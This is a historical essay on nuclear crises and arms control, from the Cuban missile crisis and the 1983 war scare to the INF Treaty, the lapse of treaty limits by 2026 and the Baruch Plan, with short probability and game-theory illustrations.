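That evening President Kennedy sent his brother Robert to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962) reports Robert Kennedy as saying that the military was demanding that the president answer fire with fire. According to the Wilson Center, the two men agreed that the United States would publicly promise not to invade Cuba and privately promise to remove its missiles from Turkey in "four or five months". Khrushchev announced on 28 October that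 he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. He seems to have been urging the Presidium to retreat before Dobrynin's report reached the meeting, so it is hard to say how much the private promise contributed to his decision.

Khrushchev tried to confirm the trade in a private letter, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, but Robert Kennedy handed it back. Former officials denied for years that there had been a deal, so for a generation the best-known example of nuclear crisis management appeared to show that firmness alone had worked.

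### B-59 and Vasily Arkhipov

Four Soviet submarines had left the Arctic for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The American crews hunting them did not know about these torpedoes. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, describes how Moscow ordered the captains to stay hidden but also to travel twice as fast as they could while hidden. The submarines were designed for cold seas. In the tropics their engine rooms passed 60°C, and on at least one boat each crew member had about a cup of fresh water a day.

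On 27 October American aircraft and destroyers trapped one of the submarines, B-59, with its batteries nearly flat. They dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. The best-known account of what happened inside is from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intelligence team on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes men fainting from the heat and bad air. After about four hours, an explosion louder than the rest shook the hull. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow and ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to prepare it, shouting that war might already have started above them. "We will die, but we will sink them all," Orlov recalls him saying. Savitsky then consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface.

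Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a different version in a 2012 interview, which the National Security Archive (2022) summarises. He placed the outburst after B-59 had surfaced, when low-flying aircraft and searchlights convinced Savitsky that he was under attack. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

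Arkhipov's only known public account is a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, published in translation as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. It supports Ketov's description of the setting. Arkhipov described planes 20 to 30 metres overhead, blinding lights and more than 300 shells fired past the submarine. He said the captain might instinctively have dived, and that once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at them or around them: "That is war." He did not say that Savitsky had called for the nuclear torpedo, or that he himself had intervened.

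Historians therefore have a second-hand account from Ketov, a guarded one from Arkhipov and a vivid one from Orlov, who told his story more than thirty years later. The brigade's own report of December 1962 is silent about any such incident on B-59. They also disagree about several facts that would affect how close the captain came to firing:

- **The rules.** One version required a special order from the defence minister before anyone used a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the captains had oral instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the hull.
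- **The signal.** Drent writes that Savitsky had received the American surfacing procedure from Moscow. Other captains said that it never reached them.
- **The gunfire.** Drent rejects a report that American Tracker aircraft fired machine guns, because they did not carry any.

Orlov describes a consultation and gives Savitsky some credit for mastering his own temper. He describes no vote, although in popular retellings three officers voted and Arkhipov alone refused. When the story became widely known in 2002, Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. That may be true, but the testimony better supports a more modest claim, that an exhausted captain spoke of using a nuclear weapon and a colleague of similar standing helped to calm him. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov could help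 partly because he could still see the American signals when Savitsky could not.

### Judgement, luck or organisations

One explanation of why there was no war is that Kennedy and Khrushchev were cautious. Theodore Voorhees argues in a book that there was never much danger of a nuclear war, though a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, reviewed with it in The American Scholar, is much more alarming. There is good evidence that the two leaders were cautious. Kennedy twice decided against an air strike, first on the missile sites and then on the battery that had killed Anderson. Khrushchev turned his ships back, and his government repeatedly told commanders in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons. Both men accepted a settlement that exposed them to criticism at home or from allies. But they had also created the danger, Khrushchev by sending the missiles and Kennedy, in part, by sponsoring attacks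 on Cuba and publicly committing himself to a response.

Their judgement also depended on poor information. The Soviet Union had sent 98 tactical nuclear warheads to Cuba, for short-range rockets, cruise missiles and bombers, according to the National Security Archive (2013). American intelligence never detected any of them. Analysts photographed rocket launchers that could fire nuclear warheads but discounted the possibility that warheads were there, and they mistook the cruise missiles for conventional coastal defences. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, was shocked to learn of the warheads from Soviet veterans in 1992. Those who recommended an invasion in 1962 did not know that American troops would land within range of these weapons.

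Khrushchev had approved the warheads, but he may not have known what his officers thought they were allowed to do with them. In September the defence ministry drafted an order letting the commander in Cuba use tactical nuclear weapons if the Americans attacked and he could not contact Moscow. The minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it, but General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the operation, said in 1992 that commanders had received the same permission orally. On 22 October Malinovsky told the commanders to prepare to repel a landing without using nuclear weapons, and on 27 October he "categorically" prohibited nuclear use without orders from Moscow.

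The National Security Archive takes the second telegram as a sign that Moscow feared unauthorised use, and concludes that Soviet forces would in all likelihood have fired tactical nuclear weapons at an American landing. That seems too confident, because the telegrams also show Moscow giving clear orders, and nobody disobeyed them. But the officers who shot down Anderson acted without permission on the same day, under far less pressure than an invasion would have brought.

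The warheads remained after the public settlement, and Soviet leaders at first planned to train Cubans to use the weapons. Mikoyan, whom Khrushchev had sent to Havana, decided during angry talks with Castro that this was too dangerous. He falsely told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law forbade transferring the weapons, and the last warheads left on 1 December. Kennedy's government knew nothing about this act of good judgement by a subordinate.

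The second explanation is luck. A Literary Hub essay calls the crisis "history's luckiest nonevent". Arkhipov happened to be on B-59 because the brigade had spread its staff among the four submarines. Maultsby got home from Siberia before Soviet fighters caught him. Neither was part of a plan to avoid war. But this explanation is hard to confirm, because it is easier to list accidents that might have led to war than to show that they would have. A nuclear torpedo fired at a destroyer would have put Kennedy under enormous pressure, but he might still have tried to contain the conflict.

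The peaceful outcome itself says little about how great the danger was. Kennedy put the odds of war at "between one out of three and even", as the Belfer Center's *Plokhy’s New Cuban Missile Crisis Book* quotes him. Imagine someone who thought beforehand that the risk was equally likely to be 1 in 3 or 1 in 100. Peace had a probability of 2/3 on the first view and 99/100 on the second. After seeing it, this person should still give the alarming view a probability of

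(2/3) ÷ (2/3 + 99/100) ≈ 40%.

A single escape should have reduced their confidence in that view only from 50% to 40%.

A third explanation concerns the organisations that carry out leaders' orders. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technical systems will occasionally fail however well people run them. These systems are complex enough for small faults to combine in ways nobody foresaw, and "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure causes the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity. Other scholars disagreed, pointing to organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which achieve very good safety records through training, back-up systems and learning from mistakes.

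Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found the forces' record less reassuring than he had expected, and several of his examples date from the missile crisis. On the night of 25 October, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin signalled nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. On 26 October, the air force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from a Californian base where crews had just put nuclear warheads on other missiles. Two days later, a satellite came into view while radar operators in New Jersey were running a training tape, and they mistakenly reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida.

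Sagan added a political point to Perrow's theory. He argued that organisations have their own interests and that people inside them hide mistakes that might bring blame, so the organisations learn less from near misses than they should. The Soviet submariners' commanders similarly tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost forty years.

On 30 October, two days after the leaders had settled, the American destroyer Blandy forced another of the submarines, B-130, to the surface. Peter Huchthausen, then a junior officer on the Blandy, recalled that its sonar operators mistook the submarine's decoys for torpedoes and that its captain prepared to fire. When B-130 surfaced, an American sailor pointed a gun at it and the submarine's captain prepared his own torpedoes. Drent warns that Huchthausen wrote in a novelistic style, so the details may not be exact.

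This theory is hard to disprove because every near miss counts as evidence that the system is dangerous, even though somebody caught the error each time, as would also happen in a safe system. But the organisational account explains more of 27 October than either of its rivals. Neither leader ordered the attack on Anderson, Maultsby's detour or the nuclear missiles on the Alaskan fighters. These were routine results of standing orders, broken communications and officers protecting their own missions. The leaders' judgement affected the danger mainly by determining how long it lasted. Each extra day on alert gave such accidents another chance to happen, and Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the confrontation quickly.

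### Would another president have struck?

*One Step from Nuclear War* (Sherwin, 2012) opens with a heading about a president who is "very acutely ill", followed by an imagined history of a "Cuban Missile War" that kills more than 200 million North Americans. The scenario raises the question of how much depended on Kennedy.

The recordings provide unusually good evidence because they show experienced people, with the same intelligence reports as Kennedy, recommending an attack. Even Senator William Fulbright, who later tried to limit the president's nuclear authority, told Kennedy on 22 October that he should invade. Someone with these views could plausibly have been president. But advisers do not bear the final responsibility, and a first reaction is a poor guide to a final decision. Kennedy's own remarks on 16 October suggested that he would order an air strike.

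The answer also depends on when the replacement happens. A different winner of the 1960 election might have handled the Bay of Pigs differently or avoided the September warning, and Khrushchev might never have sent the missiles. The comparison is cleaner if Kennedy falls ill on 16 October and someone else takes over with everything else unchanged. There is a substantial chance that this successor would have bombed Cuba. The consequences are much less certain, since they depend on whether Soviet officers would have obeyed Malinovsky's telegrams, whether Khrushchev would have retaliated elsewhere and whether either side would have stopped after the first nuclear explosion. Archives cannot settle these questions because nobody had to make those decisions.

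### The hotline and the test ban

During the crisis the two governments communicated slowly. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October reached the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. local time, according to the embassy's covering note on the letter (Khrushchev, 1962). The last part of the translation arrived in Washington about eleven hours later. On 28 October, Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on Moscow radio, partly to save time.

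In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct link, the "hotline", which began working at the end of August. It was a pair of teleprinter circuits rather than a telephone line because both sides preferred written messages that they could translate carefully. The hotline lets leaders correct misunderstandings between them and would have helped with the letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev, but it would not have helped Garbuz reach Pliyev or Savitsky reach Moscow.

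The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Talks on a ban had begun in 1958, largely because of public alarm about radioactive fallout, and the missile crisis made both leaders more willing to compromise. The main obstacle had been verifying compliance. The Americans wanted several inspections a year on Soviet territory to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three. The treaty avoided this dispute by excluding underground tests, since each side could detect the other kinds from outside the country. France and China refused to sign, and the three signatories continued to test underground for decades.

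## From the war scare of 1983 to the arms treaty of 1987

In 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union together had about twice as many nuclear weapons as during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and their relations were the worst they had been since then. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and was deploying SS-20 missiles that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO planned to respond by deploying American Pershing II and cruise missiles from late 1983. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and on 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Yet in December 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy the SS-20, Pershing II and cruise missiles.

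### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov's crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but the satellite's pictures showed no launch. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

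He was partly guessing. He did not expect a surprise attack, he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system, which had formally entered service the previous December, was unreliable. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out what had probably gone wrong. The satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the Sun happened to be in line, so high clouds above the base could have reflected sunlight into a sensor designed to detect a rocket's hot gases. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out reflected sunlight, but near the equinox it had the opposite effect.

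Petrov is often called the man who saved the world. When he was honoured at a ceremony at the United Nations in January 2006, Russia's mission there issued a press release arguing that no single person could start or prevent a nuclear war, which Bright Star Sound's *Skepticism* disputes. The Russian government had an obvious interest in this position, but Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, largely supports it. He describes the steps between an alarm and a launch as follows:

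1. The satellite centre reported to the headquarters of the early-warning army, which passed the warning and its own assessment to the air defence forces.
2. The air defence forces informed the General Staff, whose duty officer could set up a conference call. It probably had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they sent a "preliminary command". Without it, the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
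4. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of the attack, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. Only then would the leaders decide whether to launch.

The first alarm seems to have gone automatically to the General Staff, and Podvig finds no evidence that anyone there prepared to act on it. He thinks officers would probably have recognised it as false even without Petrov's report. Chatham House similarly describes the preliminary command as the step that might have followed a confirmed alarm. Soviet officers also had experience of false alarms. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program for an important visitor without telling headquarters, and every command centre up to the General Staff received warning of a Chinese missile attack. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles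 were due to land.

Podvig seems to have changed his view, since the article he co-wrote in 2000 called the incident "all but disastrous". Few Soviet documents on the subject are available, so his later account relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. A CIA report published by the National Security Archive differs from his account, describing Soviet doctrine as including launch on warning and "a strong bias for preemption". The two accounts are partly compatible, because the CIA described how the Soviet Union would fight a nuclear war, while Podvig described how its command system worked in peacetime. The same false alarm would have been much more dangerous during a crisis, when the leaders might already have sent the preliminary command.

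The Soviet system also spread the decision to launch nuclear weapons across more people than the American one did. Podvig thinks the general secretary almost certainly did not have sole authority. This mattered in September 1983, when the general secretary, Yuri Andropov, was seriously ill and had not appeared in public for more than a month.

### How dangerous was Able Archer?

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in early November in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons and NATO eventually responded with an all-out nuclear attack. Similar exercises took place every year, but this one used new message formats and simulated each alert stage from normal readiness upwards.

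Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, was the first to claim that it nearly caused a war. He recalled a telegram from Moscow on 8 or 9 November suggesting that the countdown to an American first strike might have begun. He connected the telegram with Project RYaN, a Soviet plan to detect preparations for a surprise attack from signs such as full car parks at government offices, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock.

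American records later gave the claim some support. Leonard Perroots, then in charge of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level when Soviet air forces raised theirs. In a memorandum of January 1989, he reported that the alert in one Soviet air army had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", and he asked what might have happened if the Americans had responded in kind. After interviewing more than 75 people, a presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger".

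In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles tested this account against archives in the former Warsaw Pact countries. East German officers knew the scenario in advance and described it as an exercise that did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. Soviet specialists listened to the channel that NATO would have used to release nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order. RYaN was still a research project, and its list of 292 warning signs was not complete until 1986. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise, although it had held an emergency meeting about the airliner. According to Miles, the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, just as the NATO scenario moved to nuclear use, which it would probably not have done if it feared a real attack.

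Miles is persuasive about the leaders. There is no good evidence that they expected an attack or considered striking first, and many people who would have known denied it. He is less convincing about the air bases, where the danger did not depend on the Politburo. If Perroots had recommended an alert, local commanders on each side would have seen the other side preparing aircraft for nuclear war. Nobody can say how they would have reacted, and some of the relevant Russian and American files are still secret. In November 2025, the National Security Archive reported that the State Department had removed 15 pages on Able Archer, including Perroots's memorandum, from an official history it had already published.

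The episode may have affected Reagan more than it did the Soviet leaders. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them the United States had no such intention. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later recalled him as more dismissive, but the diary is better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time. Other things influenced him too. The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* mentions a briefing around then in which Reagan learned that even a "winnable" nuclear war would kill at least 60 million people. He also wrote that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him "greatly depressed". In January 1984, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, Reagan gave a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union.

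### The freeze campaign and the European protests

Millions of people were also frightened, and many organised. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, published a proposal that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This freeze was easy to explain and did not require the United States to disarm alone. That November, voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved the freeze, even though most towns there voted for Reagan on the same day.

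On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, about a million people marched to Central Park in New York. It was probably the largest political demonstration in American history until then. That autumn, ten states held referendums on the nuclear freeze, and all but Arizona approved it. About 60% of voters were in favour.

Congress was harder to persuade. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982, by 204 votes to 202, and passed a weaker one in May 1983, by 278 to 149. The 1983 resolution was not binding, and the Senate set aside a similar measure in October. Within weeks of voting for the freeze, the House also approved money for the MX, a new long-range missile. Many members evidently saw a vote for the freeze as an easy way to satisfy worried constituents. Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost 49 of the 50 states to Reagan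 in 1984.

The European movements had the more specific aim of keeping out the new American missiles. Some 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981, and two years later demonstrations across Western Europe drew perhaps three million in a few weeks. Women camped for years outside the Greenham Common air base in England. The West German parliament nevertheless approved the missiles on 22 November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks in Geneva the next day. Neither campaign achieved its immediate demands.

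### What moved Reagan

Historians and political scientists who credit the protests with influence usually mean that the protests pushed Reagan into negotiating. He came to office deeply sceptical of arms control. In November 1981, a month after the Bonn demonstration, he offered to cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and similar weapons. This "zero option" appealed to the European public, and some Pentagon officials supported it partly because they expected the Soviets to refuse. Talks on long-range weapons began in June 1982, as the freeze campaign neared its peak.

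The historian Lawrence Wittner, who interviewed several of Reagan's officials, makes the strongest case for the movement. McFarlane told him that the White House had seen the freeze as a serious threat to congressional support for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. Wittner also points to a radio address of April 1982, in which Reagan said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and told protesters against nuclear war that he was with them. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf compared several periods of American protest and found that activism had made governments more willing to negotiate, by putting electoral pressure on them and by strengthening officials and members of Congress who already favoured talks. David Meyer, who studied the freeze in detail, was less impressed, arguing that politicians took over the cause and diluted it, after which the movement lost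 its force.

Protest helps explain why Reagan made offers when he did, but it explains much less about why the Soviet Union accepted one in 1987, after the American movement had shrunk. An essay in E-International Relations argues that only the European peace movements and a change of Soviet leadership defused the crisis over the missiles. The change of leadership is much easier to connect with the outcome. The movements may also have influenced Moscow, since several of Gorbachev's advisers knew Western scientists who campaigned for arms control. In 1986 one group of American scientists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site to show that outsiders could monitor a test ban.

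Reagan's admirers give the credit to military pressure. On this view, the Pershing missiles gave Moscow a reason to trade away its SS-20s, and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's 1983 plan for missile defences, threatened a race that the Soviet Union could not afford. The first half of this argument is plausible, because the zero option offered the Soviets much more once the United States had missiles in Europe to give up. But the Soviets first responded to the deployment by leaving the talks, and they did not return until 1985. SDI made agreement harder, as events in Iceland soon showed.

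The Soviet Union was also in economic trouble. It probably spent 15% or more of its national income on the military, growth had almost stopped, and the price of oil, its main export, roughly halved in 1986. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that this decline left Soviet leaders little choice but to retreat. It certainly gave them a reason to want less international tension. But Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, faced much the same economy and made no comparable concessions. Nor did a weak economy require the Soviet Union to give up weapons it had already built, especially since the intermediate-range missiles were a small part of the arsenal and destroying them saved little money.

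### Gorbachev, Reykjavik and the treaty

Gorbachev became general secretary in March 1985, at 54. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests that August, and in January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many Western officials dismissed this as propaganda, but it was harder to dismiss his acceptance of inspections on Soviet soil, which his predecessors had resisted since before the test-ban talks. He also came to think that the Soviet Union could be secure with fewer weapons than its enemies.

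Reagan changed less than he appeared to. He had long disliked nuclear weapons and hoped to make them obsolete, partly why he was so attached to SDI. The main changes were that he saw Soviet fears differently and had a Soviet leader he could talk to. According to the National Security Archive, he concluded after the war scare that "maybe they are scared of us" and wanted to discuss it face to face. In November 1985 he and Gorbachev met in Geneva and jointly adopted his sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won.

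They met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They provisionally agreed to halve their long-range weapons and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, then discussed abolishing ballistic missiles and, for a few minutes, all nuclear weapons. The talks failed because neither man would give way on SDI, although it was nowhere near working. Gorbachev wanted to confine research on it to laboratories for ten years, while Reagan insisted on the right to test it outside them. Reagan offered to share the finished system, but Gorbachev did not believe him.

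The meeting was also alarming because Reagan had not asked his military chiefs or his allies whether they wanted to abolish ballistic missiles. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, flew to Washington to object. People who welcome the ambition of Reykjavik may overlook how much it resembled other cases of leaders improvising on nuclear matters. But a treaty would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, a check that did not exist for an order to launch.

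In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued publicly that the Soviet Union should stop making other agreements depend on SDI. Two weeks later Gorbachev offered a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles. He also dropped the Soviet demand to count British and French weapons, and later agreed to include shorter-range missiles, among them one his generals particularly wanted to keep. In May a West German teenager landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace his defence minister and many senior officers. The Politburo, which had helped to remove Khrushchev in 1964, could still have removed Gorbachev but did not.

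Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all their nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors watched the destruction and could check former bases and factories for years afterwards. Some American conservatives compared Reagan to Neville Chamberlain, but the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. A Democratic president would probably have found it much harder to persuade Republican senators.

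### From 70,000 warheads to 12,000

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. It has since fallen by more than 80%, to roughly 12,000 in 2026, and about a fifth of these are retired weapons waiting for dismantlement. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, including retired weapons, and China has more than 600.

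The INF Treaty accounts for little of this fall, since it covered only a few per cent of the warheads and did not require either country to destroy them. It mattered because it showed that the two countries could eliminate a whole class of missile and verify the elimination. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) followed in 1991. That autumn President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, and Gorbachev responded within days. The collapse of the Soviet Union then removed much of the reason for such large arsenals.

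The agreements themselves have not lasted as well as the reductions.

| Agreement | What it limited | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Missile defences | Ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range | Ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew |
| START I (1991) | Long-range weapons | Expired in 2009 |
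| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side | Expired on 5 February 2026 |
| Agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war (1971) | No limits on arsenals | In force |

The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a cruise missile that broke the range limit, which Russia denied. President Donald Trump also objected that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. New START weakened before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it promised to respect the treaty's limits.

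Russia offered to keep the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that Washington was not interested because it did not want to restrict itself while China was expanding its arsenal. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks continued. If the deal existed, it has probably lapsed, since Kommersant found in the autumn that the two countries had no treaty limits or tacit understandings and were not negotiating new ones. No agreement now limits how many nuclear weapons the United States and Russia may have, though agreements to reduce misunderstandings survive, including that of 1971, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 still commits most other countries not to acquire nuclear weapons.

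A replacement would probably be harder to negotiate than Cold War treaties were. Trump wants China to take part, while China wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts first. Russia wants to count British and French weapons, a demand that Gorbachev dropped. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* also reports that France plans to enlarge its arsenal and will no longer disclose its size, which would complicate any such count.

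Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) called the summit unprecedented. The three leaders promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, and Xi proposed a three-way system for communicating in a crisis, but they did not agree to any limits. The White House statement repeated Reagan's 1982 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

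### Gains that depend on leaders

The INF Treaty would probably not have been signed in 1987 without Gorbachev. The Politburo had older and more conventional candidates in 1985. Economic decline might have pushed any of them towards a deal, but that could have taken another decade. Reagan was less essential, since another president might have accepted the same concessions, though perhaps without winning 93 votes in the Senate. One case cannot show how often individuals matter this much, but it shows that the concentrated power that makes a reckless leader dangerous can also let a determined one make peace quickly.

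The results outlasted both men's time in office. A later leader would have needed years and a great deal of money to rebuild the 2,692 missiles. The treaty was easier to undo, because a president could withdraw with six months' notice and no vote in Congress, even though ratifying it had taken a two-thirds vote of the Senate.

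## International control of weapons: the Baruch Plan and the Biological Weapons Convention

The inspectors who watched the destruction of American and Soviet missiles after 1987 knew roughly how many there were and where to find them. Controlling a whole technology is harder, because inspectors also have to look for weapons that no government admits to having. In 1946, while it was the only country with the bomb, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, with inspections, but could not get the Soviet Union to agree. In 1972 governments agreed to ban biological weapons but gave nobody the power to inspect.

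### The American proposal of 1946

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt about a post-war nuclear arms race in 1944, a year before the first bomb test. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace how such worries became official American policy within two years. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to the creation of a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the American government needed a plan to present to it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, asked a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to write one.

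Oppenheimer's group argued in March 1946 that inspection alone would fail. The same plants can make material for power stations and for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what the owners intended. The group wanted an international body to own and run the dangerous plants.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman trusted Baruch to defend American interests and would not give up the bomb without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build one. Baruch kept the international body and added penalties. He set out the proposal in a speech on 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

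The new authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and manage every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, partly so that its staff could recognise an illegal programme. Countries could still use research reactors, medical tracers and some nuclear power under licence. This division would make inspection much simpler, because finding anyone else running a dangerous plant would be "an unambiguous danger signal", whatever the owner said it was for.

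The steps would follow a fixed order:

1. Countries would agree on a charter for the authority, which would soon begin surveying the world's uranium and thorium.
2. The authority would take control in stages, and the United States would hand over more information and more of its own plants at each stage.
3. Once the system was working and the penalties were in place, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

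Baruch gave no dates. He thought another country would need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but perhaps only 12 months if it seized one of the authority's plants. He therefore wanted punishment to be quick. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, and Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

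### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Only the United States had atomic weapons, probably about nine bombs. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council would keep its veto. On 1 July, less than two weeks after Gromyko spoke, the United States began a series of atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

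Soviet diplomats said the American plan was meant to preserve the United States' atomic monopoly. Nuremberg Media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021) is sympathetic to this view and stresses that the authority would have decided by majority vote, outside the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. The Soviets had good reason to fear being outvoted in 1946, when most members of the United Nations were friendly to the United States. Foreign inspectors would also have learned where the Soviet Union kept its uranium and factories while American bombers could still attack them.

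The Soviet position on inspection softened that autumn, at least in public. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. A scientific adviser complained in October that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, but kept these bodies within the Security Council system.

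At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further. OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, says the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

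### Who disarms first?

A simple game shows why the order of steps caused so much trouble. Suppose each country values the outcomes as follows. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| Outcome | Value to the United States | Value to the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has the bomb | 3 | 3 |
| Both have the bomb | 1 | 1 |
| Only the United States has it | 4 | 0 |
| Only the Soviet Union has it | 0 | 4 |

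With these values, the two countries face a prisoners' dilemma. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union gives up its programme while the United States still has its weapons. The United States can then disarm and get 3, or keep its bombs and get 4. Soviet leaders who expect the United States to keep its bombs will refuse the deal and build their own, which leaves each side with 1. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States destroys its bombs first, the Soviet Union is tempted to continue its programme in secret, and American leaders who foresee this refuse the deal.

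Inspection can rescue the agreement if it catches cheating early enough for the other side to rearm. Let p be the chance of that, and suppose that both countries end up with the bomb after a cheat is caught. Cheating is then worth

4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p,

which is less than 3 when p is above one third. That is an undemanding standard. But if being the only nuclear power is worth 10 rather than 4, inspectors need to catch cheating at least 78% of the time. The more decisive a weapon is, the better the inspection has to be.

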